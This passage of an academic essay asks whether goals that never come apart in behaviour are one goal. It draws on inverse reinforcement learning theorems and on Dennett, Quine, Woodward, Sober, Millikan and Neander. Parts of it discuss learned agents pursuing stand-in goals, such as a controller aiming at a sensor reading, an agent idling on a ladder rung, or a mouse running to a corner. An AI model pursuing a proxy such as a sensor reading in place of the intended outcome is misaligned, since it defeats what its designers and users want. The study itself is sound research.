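However, they also prove that no number of experts is enough if the state includes an exogenous variable, one whose evolution doesn't depend on the agent's actions or anything else in the state. Suppose the heater's controller also earned 10 points for every sunny day. It can't influence the sun, so the extra points would never change its behaviour, even in a sunnier climate. Its behaviour therefore can't separate "keep the room warm" from "keep the room warm and have sunny days" unless someone gives it power over the weather. Observing experts in different environments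 may still reveal enough to predict behaviour in a new one.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier result that potential shaping of the mouse's rewards leaves the best routes unchanged in every maze, because the two results make different assumptions about what rewards can depend on. For example, a reward of one point for every hour that begins warm differs by potential shaping from a reward of half a point for every hour that ends warm. Both lead to the same behaviour whatever anyone does to the heater, provided that γ stays at 0.5. Rolland and colleagues consider only rewards that depend on the current state and action, which excludes rewards that depend on how the hour ends. Observers who can't justify this restriction shouldn't expect two environments to identify the reward up to a constant.

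### Experts who are only nearly optimal

Rolland's theorem also assumes that the observer knows the experts' policies exactly. In practice, the observer has a finite number of demonstrations and can find only a reward under which the experts are close to optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that such a reward can be badly wrong even when the rank condition holds.

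Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also called 0 and 1. The experts earn 1 point for each step in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with a probability of 0.75, whatever the expert does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But under the opposite reward, which takes away a point for each step in state 1, the first expert is also exactly optimal because its actions have no effect, and the second falls short by an amount that shrinks with β.

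The evidence against the opposite reward is very weak. If β is 0.01, the expert takes action 0 in state 0 about 49.8 per cent of the time, and an agent with the opposite reward would take it about 50.2 per cent. An observer would need roughly 130,000 of these choices to tell the two apart with a 5 per cent chance of error.

The mistake lowers the true reward an agent earns in a third environment, where state 0 always leads to state 1, and an agent in state 1 can either stay or go back to state 0. Ignoring the bonus for variety, an agent with the true reward would stay in state 1 and earn a point every step, while an agent trained on the opposite reward would leave state 1 whenever it could and earn a point only every other step.

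Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with principal angles, which measure how different two environments' transition probabilities are. They prove that if the environments differ enough, and the experts are close enough to optimal under the learned reward, that reward will work well under any transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues had already warned that a system of equations can have a unique solution and still be very sensitive to small errors in the data.

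### Why outcome and reading stay together

Watching perfect experts in very different environments can't show whether they are rewarded for an outcome or for a sensor's reading of it if the two always match. Suppose the heater's controller gets the room's state from a sensor that is always right. Then there are only two possible states. Either the room is cold and the sensor reads "cold", or the room is warm and the sensor reads "warm". Listing the rewards for these states in order gives (0, 1) for both "a point when the room is warm" and "a point when the sensor reads warm".

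The two goals are therefore the same reward function described in two ways. Unplugging the heater correctly identifies this function up to a constant, as (c, 1 + c). A third environment would add nothing, but knowing the function doesn't show whether the controller is pursuing the warmth or the reading.

The rewards differ only when the list includes a state where the sensor is wrong, for example because somebody has put a lamp beside it.

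| State | Reward for a warm room | Reward for a warm reading |
|---|---|---|
| Room cold, reading cold | 0 | 0 |
| Room warm, reading warm | 1 | 1 |
| Room cold, reading warm | 0 | 1 |

No constant turns one of these columns into the other. But listing the mismatched state provides no data about it. The equations behind the rank test use the frequency of each action in each state, and if no reachable environment contains a lamp, the observer has no frequencies for the mismatched state. Cao and colleagues make the same point in a proof about tasks of fixed length, where the reward for an inaccessible state can't be identified because the observer learns nothing about the agent's actions there.

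The reward function is therefore identified up to a constant only on the states that the analyst has included and observed. This limit is easy to overlook, because a list of states compiled from a log will omit the mismatched state. The rank test will then succeed without revealing the omission, and someone may install the controller in a room with a lamp.

Treating the outcome and the reading as separate features doesn't help either. Rolland and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as w₁ times the outcome plus w₂ times the reading, but it requires the features to be linearly independent. They apply it to a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest. The model includes an exogenous productivity shock, so data from two experts can't determine an unrestricted reward. If the analyst knows the reward is a weighted sum of sales,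 capital and investment, the same data determine all three weights exactly. If the analyst added "reported sales" as a fourth feature, and the reports were always accurate, the data would determine the sum of the weights on actual and reported sales, but not each weight separately.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) explains that an environment can teach only as much about the reward weights as the differences in features between its possible runs allow. In the paper's example, two grids have the same features but different layouts. Teaching in one grid yields a reward that works in both, but teaching in the other leaves some rewards possible that fail in the first. Varying the layout therefore often helps, but it can't show how the weight is divided between an outcome and a reading that always match.

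### Means and ends

A similar problem arises when an observer can't tell whether somebody wants a thing for itself or for what it leads to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine that Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes the taste but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. Offering Alice a healthy ice cream is an intervention that would separate these two explanations.

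They distinguish a state's reward, r, from its value, V, which also counts the rewards that the state is expected to lead to. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and up to 1, which is the degree of conflation. The definition assumes that V isn't itself just r rescaled and shifted by a constant.

Their main example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental state −1 and the terminal state a large number M. An agent that chooses "move" in the common state reaches the instrumental state with a small probability, ε. In the instrumental state, it can choose "stay" or "move" to the terminal state, from which it returns to the common state. If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, always moving earns an average of about 0.97 per step, while always staying in the instrumental state earns −1, the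 worst possible average.

Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental state 5 instead of −1. Staying there seems to earn 5 per step, while moving on seems to earn only about 1, because the agent will spend most of its time waiting in the common state. Theorem 1 shows that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to this worst outcome if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof in the extended version by Marklund and colleagues shows that an M above 900 and an ε below 1/30 are enough when β is 0.1.

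Theorem 2 describes how conflation can arise. Suppose people compare two steps from the same state and consider where each leads, but the learning method assumes they judge only by immediate reward. With unlimited data connecting all the states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. In the example, the learned rewards for the common, instrumental and terminal states would be about 0, 97 and 99. An agent trained on them would stay in the instrumental state forever. Theorem 3 shows that this happens for any ε between 0 and 1 if M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only about 1.01 when ε is 0.01.

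Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 covers only this example and that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases. They point to similar behaviour in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. Agents trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

All this depends on the agent being able to have the means without the end. If we remove the option of staying in the instrumental state, every visit there leads to the terminal state, so in the long run every policy visits the two equally often. Rewards of −1 for the means and 100 for the end then give each policy the same average reward as 99 for the means and 0 for the end. The two goals are inseparable, but conflating them does no harm, since always moving on is now optimal even under the learned rewards of 0, 97 and 99.

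The rank test can detect this problem because the means and the end are separate states with separate rewards, unlike the outcome and its reading. If the means always leads to the end, nothing else leads to the end, and the discount factor stays the same, then some of the reward can shift from the end to the means without changing behaviour in any of the environments. This makes the matrix's rank too low, so the analyst can tell that the experts' behaviour hasn't identified the reward.

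## Do goals that never come apart count as one goal?

If a room's temperature and its sensor's reading always match, no observation can favour "keep the room at 20" over "keep the reading at 20" as the thermostat's goal. These may be two goals that nobody can tell apart, or one goal described in two ways. Philosophers have faced the same choice with rival translations of a language and rival theories of physics. Some of their arguments imply that the thermostat's candidate goals are the same, some that they are different, and others that there is no fact about which one it has.

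These answers partly concern different questions. One is whether the goals themselves differ, meaning whether anything could satisfy one and not the other. Another is whether a particular system has one goal rather than the other. Two goals may be quite different even if nothing about a simple device determines which of them it has.

### The case for one goal

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes a way of predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional strategy. The observer treats an object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett holds that if the strategy reliably predicts an object's behaviour in many situations, the object really has beliefs and desires. Its beliefs and desires are those that the most predictive interpretation attributes to it, and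 there is nothing further to discover about them.

Inseparable goals seem to count as one goal. If "keep the room at 20" and "keep the reading at 20" always lead to the same predictions, an observer makes the same claim by attributing either one.

One objection to Dennett's strategy is that it works on anything. We could say that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, and then predict correctly that it won't move. Dennett replies that the strategy adds nothing here, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit that.

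Dennett takes a second objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle would have no need to attribute goals to us, so perhaps goals exist only for observers with limited minds. Dennett answers with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians could predict each movement of the broker's fingers on the phone, but if they failed to notice that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market, they would miss a real pattern in human behaviour.

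This answer creates a difficulty for the view that inseparable goals are one. The broker's pattern includes what would have happened if the broker had placed the order differently. A thermostat's pattern should then include what it would do beside a lamp, even if nobody can put a lamp there. Otherwise, the number of goals would depend on the observer. A tenant who can't reach the sensor would count one goal where the manufacturer counts two, and fitting a lock to the case could turn two goals into one without changing the thermostat. Dennett rejects this relativity. He holds that observers can choose whether to use the strategy, but that how well it would work is objective. If so, his account merges two goals only if they lead to the same predictions in every possible environment, not just the ones somebody can reach.

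A formal version of the strategy raises another problem. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) assumes that a theorist knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist imagines an environment that receives the system's actions, sends back sensor values and registers at each step whether the system has succeeded, which the system itself may be unable to detect. If no other policy would have a better chance of succeeding at least once, the theorist may treat the system as believing that it is in this environment and aiming to succeed there. The imagined environment therefore represents a goal and a set of beliefs together.

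McGregor and colleagues prove that every system fits at least one such description, and that any behaviour with no element of chance is the only optimal behaviour for some pair of goal and beliefs. It is always enough to suppose the system believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently destroy its chance of success. A mouse that runs to the cheese therefore fits both "reach the cheese" and "make precisely these moves, because any others would be fatal". The framework provides no way to rank these interpretations.

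Reaching the cheese and making these exact moves are different goals, since the mouse could reach the cheese by another route. So two goals aren't the same goal just because each, combined with suitable beliefs, fits all of a system's behaviour.

Dennett's rules for attributing beliefs rule out the strange interpretation, on which the mouse believes a wrong turn would be fatal. An observer should normally credit a system with the relevant truths that its experience has made available, and needs a special explanation for any false belief. An ordinary mouse has had no experience to suggest that a wrong turn would be fatal. The rules don't help with the thermostat, because both of its candidate goals fit the same true beliefs as long as the sensor is accurate.

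Dennett also doubts that a simple thermostat has a goal about temperature, because the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. He imagines gradually adding an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear, enough knowledge of geography to infer that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to buy fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, until only one interpretation fits in practice, although others remain possible in principle. The additions also make goals easier to separate, because an observer can see what the device does when people are shivering and the sensor reads 20.

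Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A mouse that heads for some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and they argue that several such interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a model fits a system. But an experimenter can separate many of these goals by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first. If several interpretations have worked so far, that is a reason to do the experiment and doesn't show that they are equally valid.

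### The case for two goals

Interventionism is a theory of causation that the philosopher James Woodward developed. In Eberhardt's account of it in *Direct Cause*, x is a direct cause of z, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on x would change z or its probability while other interventions hold the rest of the set fixed. For example, a car's fuel level counts as a direct cause of whether the engine starts because filling the tank makes a difference when the battery is charged, even though it makes none when the battery is dead.

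By the same standard, two goals are different if at least one possible intervention would make them require different behaviour. Putting a lamp beside the sensor would do this, so the room goal and the reading goal are different even if nobody can ever put one there.

This fits how people normally think about access. A builder who seals the sensor into a wall prevents an experiment but doesn't change either goal. If the wall later cracks and lets in sunlight, we would say the light exposed a difference between the goals, not that it created a second goal.

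It is hard to say what "possible" means. Woodward counts the Moon's gravity as a cause of the tides even though nobody can move the Moon and leave everything else alone, so he can't mean "feasible". Eberhardt thinks the condition must cover at least all physically possible interventions, but finds it unclear how much further it extends.

If the condition covers every environment that we can coherently describe, even gerrymandered goals count as separate. "Reach the coin" and "reach the coxit" differ only in levels too large for anyone to build, but we can describe such a level without contradiction. Being able to describe it gives us no evidence about which goal the program has. We can predict what the tides would do if the Moon moved because we have independent evidence for Newton's theory. But to predict where the program would go in a level too large to build, we would usually have to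 know its goal already.

An interventionist can reply that this objection confuses what makes two goals different with how we find out which one a system has. The reply seems right, but it limits what interventionism can establish. Interventionism gives a clear reason to say that the coin goal and the coxit goal differ. To say that the program has the coin goal and not the coxit goal, we need some reason to think that it would behave like a system with the coin goal in the oversized level.

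### A difference that no experiment on the listed variables can show

Woodward's definition also depends on which variables are in the set. *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (Eberhardt 2013) tests it with two models, PM2 and PM3. Researchers can observe and set three variables, x, y and z, each either 0 or 1. Two hidden variables, u and v, behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. In both models, x affects y, y affects z, u affects x and z, and v affects y and z. In PM3 but not PM2, x also affects z directly.

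The models use the same probabilities except when x and y are both 1. The table gives the probability that z is then 1.

| Hidden variables | PM2 | PM3 |
|---|---|---|
| u = 1, v = 1 | 0.8 | 0.825 |
| u = 1, v = 0 | 0.8 | 0.775 |
| u = 0, v = 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| u = 0, v = 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If an experimenter sets both x and y to 1, the four combinations of hidden variables are equally likely. PM3 then gives a probability of (0.825 + 0.775 + 0.7 + 0.9)/4 = 0.8, the same as PM2.

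Other experiments on x, y and z don't distinguish the models either. Suppose researchers observe that x is 1 without setting it. Then u is more likely to be 1, but the two PM3 figures for u = 1 average 0.8, and so do the two for u = 0. Observing that y is also 1 provides no information about v, because when x is 1, y has the same probability of being 1 whatever v is. The models therefore agree under passive observation and in every experiment that sets one or more of the three variables.

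Exposing the difference would require controlling the hidden variables too. With u, v and y all fixed at 1, changing x from 0 to 1 raises the probability that z = 1 from 0.8 to 0.825 in PM3 but leaves it at 0.8 in PM2.

In PM3, x is a direct cause of z relative to the set of all five variables, but not relative to x, y and z alone. Eberhardt accepts that this isn't a contradiction, because the definition always refers to a set, but he finds it uncomfortable. A team that studies only x, y and z can correctly report that x has no direct effect on z, while a team that studies all five variables can correctly report that it has one. It is normal for a direct cause to become an indirect one when researchers discover an intermediate step. But in PM3, adding u and v reveals a new direct effect, although neither lies between x and z.

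A third model, PM1, also has a direct effect of x on z. It agrees with PM2 under passive observation and in every experiment that sets only one variable. But if someone sets x to 0 and y to 1, the probability that z is 1 is 0.8 in PM2 and about 0.78 in PM1. However large their samples, researchers can separate these two models only if they can set two variables at once.

We can turn the PM2 and PM3 figures into a pair of goals. Suppose a system chooses x and y, and the numbers are its utilities instead of probabilities. As long as it can't find out the values of u and v, each choice has the same expected utility under both goals, so the goals have the same optimal policies. If the system learns that u and v are both 1, its best choice under the PM3 goal is to set x and y to 1, which is worth 0.825 instead of 0.8. Under the PM2 goal, every choice is still worth 0.8, so the system has no reason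 to prefer any of them.

Whether two goals are the same can therefore depend on which variables we list. The heater's two goals were likewise the same reward function until the list of states included one where the sensor was wrong. We could try to avoid this dependence by calling two goals different if any larger set of variables would separate them. Researchers could then show that two goals are different by finding such a set, but they could never show by experiment that two goals are the same, because they might always have left out a variable.

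An interventionist might try to rule out cases like PM3 by assuming faithfulness, which excludes accidental independence. PM3 violates this condition because x acts on z, yet z doesn't depend on x when an experimenter sets both x and y. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* shows that, in a similar pair of models, the probabilities would have zero chance of balancing exactly as required if they were drawn at random from a continuous range. He adds that an approximate balance would be enough to mislead researchers with a limited sample. Faithfulness is even less safe to assume for an outcome and its sensor reading, since engineers deliberately make the two match.

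Woodward's definition also leaves out soft interventions, which change how a variable responds to its causes without fixing its value. Eberhardt finds that one such intervention can separate his similar pair without anyone observing the hidden variables. A version of it also separates PM3 from PM2. Suppose an experimenter alters y so that, when x and v are both 1, the probability that y is 1 rises from 0.8 to 0.85. If the experimenter also sets x to 1, then among the cases where y is 1, the probability that z is 1 falls to about 0.799 in PM3 but stays at 0.8 in PM2. Detecting this difference with a 5 per cent chance of error would take about 1.3 million such cases. Checking every experiment that fixes variables at chosen values is therefore not enough to show that two goals are inseparable.

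### The case for no fact of the matter

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that there may be no fact about what another person's words refer to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains his example of a linguist learning an unknown language. A speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, so the linguist translates the word as "rabbit". But an undetached part of a rabbit is present whenever a rabbit is, so "undetached rabbit part" fits the same evidence.

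The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Quine replied that the speaker's expression for "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case the speaker would answer "yes" whether "gavagai" meant "rabbit" or "rabbit part". People who ask a program about its goal face a similar difficulty. If it answers that its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees, they still have to establish whether "room" refers to the room or to the sensor's reading.

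Noam Chomsky objected that this is only the ordinary problem of choosing between theories that fit the same data. Physicists face it too, and they don't conclude that there is no fact about the physical world. Quine answered that translation has an additional problem. Even if we had settled on a complete physical theory, and with it every physical fact, rival translations would still fit. Since Quine believed that the physical facts fix all the others, he concluded that nothing could make one translation right and the other wrong.

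*Quine's Indeterminacy* (George, 2014) explains that, for Quine, saying "gavagai" refers to rabbits just means that a certain way of pairing the speaker's words with ours fits all the observable behaviour. If another pairing fits equally well, neither is the uniquely correct one. Quine didn't think of reference as a hidden relation that causes people to speak as they do, and could be discovered like a new particle.

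Much of the disagreement about inseparable goals depends on whether there is a fact about which one a system has. If a goal is a hidden cause of behaviour, there is such a fact, though an observer may be unable to discover it. If attributing a goal is only a way of organising behaviour, there is no such fact when two attributions organise it equally well. But if a system's history or inner workings also bear on its goal, a tie on behaviour alone isn't enough to conclude that there is no fact.

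Dennett reached a conclusion like Quine's and applied it to purposes as well as meanings. His example, from *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), is a drinks machine with a device that accepts American quarters. Extracts from *The Intentional Stance* (1987), reproduced on a Rutgers website, describe how the device enters a certain physical state when someone inserts a quarter. Some worthless metal slugs also put it into this state, and people call that a mistake. The owners then ship the device to Panama, where it works just as well on the quarter-balboa, a coin of the same weight, size and material. There the device is wrong to accept an American quarter, although in the United States it would have been wrong to accept a quarter-balboa.

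The device responds to coins exactly as before, so its behaviour can't explain why different responses are now mistakes. Dennett's explanation is that the people around the device now have different intentions for it. He applies the same rules to humans, with natural selection in place of the designer. He says that if more than one interpretation of a thing's function is well supported, there is no fact of the matter about which is right.

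The goals "accept American quarters" and "accept quarter-balboas" can be separated, because anyone with one coin of each kind can produce a case where they require different behaviour. The device will accept both coins, which is a mistake under either goal, so this test doesn't show which goal it has. Suppose its owner installs it where both coins circulate and has never thought about the difference. On Dennett's view, there would presumably be no fact about which goal the device has, even though the two goals are clearly different.

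Dennett also discusses a tribe who use the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes, which so far has always been methane. Visitors bring some acetylene, another hydrocarbon gas, and the tribe call it "glug" too. They have made a mistake if the word means methane, but not if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon. Nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions decides between these meanings. When the visitors teach them chemistry, the tribe will have to adopt one meaning, but it doesn't follow that they had that meaning all along.

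The same may be true of a system that first encounters an intervention that separates its candidate goals. Suppose a controller has learned to heat rooms using only perfect sensors, and then learns about lamps. If it starts to correct for them, this may reveal the goal it always had, or the controller may only now be acquiring a definite goal. The test is better evidence about the past if the controller can't change during the test, because its response then comes from dispositions it already had.

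Several philosophers, including Simon Blackburn and John Searle, have objected that Quine's argument proves too much. If there is no fact about what anyone means, there is none about what I mean, yet I seem to know that my word "rabbit" refers to rabbits. People also seem to know that they want a warm room rather than a high reading. George replies on Quine's behalf that "my word 'rabbit' refers to rabbits" is trivially true within one's own language, and that indeterminacy arises only when one person translates another.

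This reply may save Quine from paradox, but most people can also tell us what they would do about a lamp beside the sensor, even if nobody could ever put one there. If they answer honestly, someone who wants a warm room will answer differently from someone who wants a high reading. Asking the question is then a separating intervention, as long as we can interpret and trust the answer. A thermostat can't answer, so more goals may be inseparable for a thermostat than for a person.

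David Lewis's view that some properties are more natural than others offers another way to resist Quine, because it would make rabbits a better candidate for the meaning of "gavagai" than undetached rabbit parts. In his earlier work Lewis was willing to accept a mild indeterminacy between rabbits and brief time-slices of rabbits, but he later used naturalness to avoid more radical kinds. For goals, naturalness helps less with the thermostat than with the coin and the coxit, because a room's temperature and its sensor's reading are both ordinary properties.

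### Do equivalent rivals stay equivalent?

Goals that are inseparable today may become separable later. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin made a similar point about scientific theories in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991). Two theories are empirically equivalent if they have the same observable consequences. Quine had argued that rival theories could be equivalent even relative to all possible evidence. Laudan and Leplin replied that a theory makes predictions only with the help of other assumptions, such as how an instrument works. Scientists revise these assumptions and invent new instruments, so any judgement that two theories are equivalent is provisional.

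André Kukla replied in 1993 that we can attach a date to the judgement that two theories are equivalent. If they are equivalent given everything scientists accept at a certain time, scientists at that time can't use observations to choose between them. Kukla also argued that anyone can construct a permanent rival to a theory, for example by adding that the world obeys the theory only while somebody is observing it. Laudan and Leplin refused to count this as a genuine rival because it takes all its predictions from the original theory.

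Their argument from new instruments works well for sensors. A sensor that nobody can reach today may be easy to heat in ten years, so an observer who can't separate two goals now shouldn't conclude that they are one. The definition of inseparability already allows for this by specifying a party and a date. The argument doesn't affect the coxit, which is defined by the largest level anyone will ever be able to build. To exclude the coxit goal, we would need something like Laudan and Leplin's complaint that it is derived entirely from the coin goal. But as Goodman showed with "grue", a person who started with the coxit could make the same complaint about the coin.

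Laudan and Leplin also argued that empirically equivalent theories may have unequal support. The magnetism of ancient rocks is evidence for continental drift, which implies that the climates of different regions have changed. Laudan and Leplin took the magnetism to support this claim about climate too, although the claim makes no predictions about magnetism. Similarly, evidence that a company designs its thermostats for comfort might support the room goal without changing any prediction about what a thermostat will do.

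This argument relies on the principle that evidence for a theory also supports whatever the theory implies, which has exceptions. Learning that a card is red doubles the probability that it is the ace of hearts, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, but leaves the probability that it is an ace at 1 in 13. In the geological case the inference is reasonable because the magnetism is evidence that continents moved, and that movement would change the climate. To make a similar inference about the thermostat, we would need a well-supported theory that connects what designers want with what their devices pursue.

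### Goals that coincide by necessity

The room goal and the reading goal would differ beside a lamp, and the coin goal and the coxit goal would differ in a large enough level. Other pairs of goals can't differ in any circumstances. Every polygon has as many angles as sides, so "collect three-sided figures" and "collect three-angled figures" have the same results in any world we can coherently describe. The link between having a heart and having kidneys is weaker, because even if every animal with a heart also had kidneys, we could still conceive of an animal with only one of them.

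If exactly the same possible outcomes would satisfy two goals, the goals lead to the same predictions about an ideal agent, and no possible intervention makes them require different behaviour. Dennett's account and the interventionist standard therefore both imply that they are one goal. To count them as two, we would have to distinguish goals by how a system represents them as well as by what would satisfy them.

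We have good reason to make such distinctions for beliefs because, as McGregor and colleagues point out, someone can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Philosophers call a distinction hyperintensional if it separates descriptions that are true in exactly the same possible situations. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't represent such distinctions, and suggest that explaining a system's delays and errors would require an account of how it processes information. Somebody filling a jar until the square of the number of biscuits is 49 will probably work more slowly than somebody counting to seven, and may make different mistakes.

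Errors of this kind don't show that the goals have different conditions for success. Suppose one machine collects triangles by counting corners and another by counting sides. Wear has rounded off one corner of a triangle on a card, so the first machine counts two corners and rejects the card, while the second counts three sides and accepts it. If the worn figure still counts as a triangle, the first machine is wrong under either description of the goal, and if it doesn't, the second is. The card shows that the machines recognise triangles differently, but both goals require a machine to collect the same figures.

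How an agent represents a goal can also affect its behaviour when the agent lacks information. Rajcic and Søgaard mention an astronaut who is travelling to the Evening Star and learns from an astronomer that it is Venus. Before then, the astronaut might have turned down a seat on a rocket to Venus, and an observer could take the refusal as evidence that reaching the Evening Star and reaching Venus are different goals. But once the astronaut knows that they are the same planet, the reason for refusing disappears. By contrast, the thermostat's two goals require different settings once the controller learns about the lamp.

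## Can history, inner workings or simplicity decide between them?

When no experiment can make two goals require different behaviour, philosophers and computer scientists have chosen between them by considering the system's history, its inner workings or which goal is simpler. An observer discovers the goal when the tie-breaker is a fact about the system that its behaviour left open, but stipulates it when the tie-breaker is only a rule about which description to prefer.

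### Selection of and selection for

Evolution and training both keep what works and discard the rest. The philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to explain how such a process can favour one of two properties that always occur together. In his 1984 description, reproduced in the blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017), a closed cylinder holds balls of several sizes and a stack of discs with holes in them. The holes get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one, so shaking the cylinder sends the smallest balls to the bottom. All the smallest balls happen to be black. Sober says that there has been selection *of* both black balls and small ones, but selection *for* only small ones, because size determines which balls pass through the holes.

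Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines the same distinction for living things. There is selection of a trait if individuals with it have higher average fitness than those without it, and selection for the trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the heart. Hearts have always pumped and thumped, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive.

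We can't tell from a list of the balls that reached the bottom whether the toy sorts by size or by colour, because the two properties always went together in that list. We know it sorts by size because we have learned from other holes and other balls that a hole stops any ball that is too wide, whatever its colour. Causal knowledge of this kind adds information that the record of selection lacks.

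The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that facts about selection for a trait would require either someone who chooses or general laws about which traits are fitter, and that evolution has neither. Sober replies that if that were right, nobody could truly say that farm pests had undergone selection for resistance to the insecticide DDT. Fodor also accepted that a toy like Sober's selects for shape and not colour because of how its mechanism works. Sober sees no reason why mechanisms in nature couldn't likewise determine which trait is selected for.

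Training also has a mechanism, the program that computes the reward. If a simulated mouse always finds cheese in the top-left corner, this program still responds to the cheese and not to the corner, so by Sober's definition training selected for reaching the cheese. But the mouse may have learned to run to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that agents that did badly when the layout separated the two goals were mainly pursuing the stand-in goal, and had not simply lost the ability to find their way. The history of selection therefore shows what the reward depended on, which may not be what the agent now pursues. Calling the cheese the mouse's real goal, and running to an empty corner a malfunction, would be a stipulation, and it would predict the mouse's behaviour badly.

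### Flies or small dark things?

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Suppose that in its natural habitat all such things are flies. We can then ask whether the state of the frog's visual system that triggers the snap represents flies or small, dark, moving things. A frog that snaps at a rolling black bead has made a mistake if the state represents flies, but not if it represents small, dark, moving things.

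Fodor raised a general form of this difficulty, the disjunction problem. If flies and beads both trigger the state, it could represent "fly or bead", in which case the frog is never wrong. One possible answer is that evolution gives the frog's visual system a function that it can fail to perform. Fodor objected that snapping at small, dark, moving things was exactly as useful to the frog's ancestors as snapping at flies, because these were the same things. We can describe the function either way, and the facts of selection don't favour either description.

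The usual reply is that selection for a property depends on what that property causes, so two properties that always occur together can still have different roles. This reply works for the heart but not for the frog. Ancestral frogs got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, so the detecting and the feeding both contributed to their survival. The philosopher Karen Neander gives the example of an antelope gene that changes the shape of haemoglobin. The animal takes up more oxygen, so it can climb to higher ground, where it finds better pasture and becomes healthier. Selection favoured the gene because of all these effects. A problem of this kind would remain even if flies and small dark things had often occurred separately.

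Neander and Ruth Millikan, another philosopher, pick out different links in the frog's causal chain. Millikan looks at the mechanism that uses the visual state, here the one that catches prey, and asks what had to be true when using the state helped such mechanisms to spread. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so she concludes that the state represents frog food. Neander looks at what the visual system evolved to respond to. It has never been sensitive to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that a system doesn't have, so she concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving.

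The encyclopedia describes an imaginary case from the philosopher Paul Pietroski, in which creatures called kimu were colour-blind until a mutation let them see red. They enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill each morning to watch the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's new brain state represents a space with fewer snorf, while on Neander's it represents red. Pietroski points out that if somebody planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. This separates the two candidates as well as any experiment could, but Millikan can still say that the kimu have made a fatal mistake about where the snorf are, and Neander can still say that they saw red correctly.

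Millikan and Neander agree about how the kimu evolved and what these creatures would do, so more detail of either kind would not necessarily settle their disagreement. Both would deny that they are merely stipulating an answer. They regard their theories as accounts of what representation really is, comparable to the discovery that water is H₂O, and they expect the better theory to give the right results across many creatures. Neander argues, for example, that her account fits how scientists explain vision. Researchers do describe visual systems by what triggers them. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, a paper on this problem, discusses dragonfly neurons that stay silent until a target of a certain size moves in a certain direction. But this is evidence for a general theory of representation, which the observer must accept before using the frog's history to decide whether it represents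 flies.

### Outcome and reading in a system's history

Causal role helps more with an outcome and its reading, because one causes the other. A frog's eye responds to prey only by responding to the light that the prey reflects. Under Neander's rule for such cases, the resulting state represents the prey if selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the prey, and not the reverse. The rule applies even if the light and the prey always occurred together. Collier, in *Seeing Past Causes*, distinguishes Neander's theory, on which a state has the function of being caused by what it represents, from theories on which it has the function of varying with what it represents. A theory that relies only on correlation has trouble with such cases, because if two things always vary together, a state that varies with one also varies with the other.

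Neander's rule is about perception, but we can try to extend it to goals. Engineers who build a thermostat choose a sensor because it responds to the room. They control the reading as a means of controlling the room, so this history favours the room goal. Suppose instead that the controller learned its behaviour from rewards that a program computed from the reading. Training kept whatever behaviour brought the reading to 20, and heating the room was a means to that, so this history favours the reading goal. A device can have both histories if engineers choose a sensor because it responds to the room and then train a controller on its readings. To get a single answer, we would have to decide whether the engineers' choice or the training counts.

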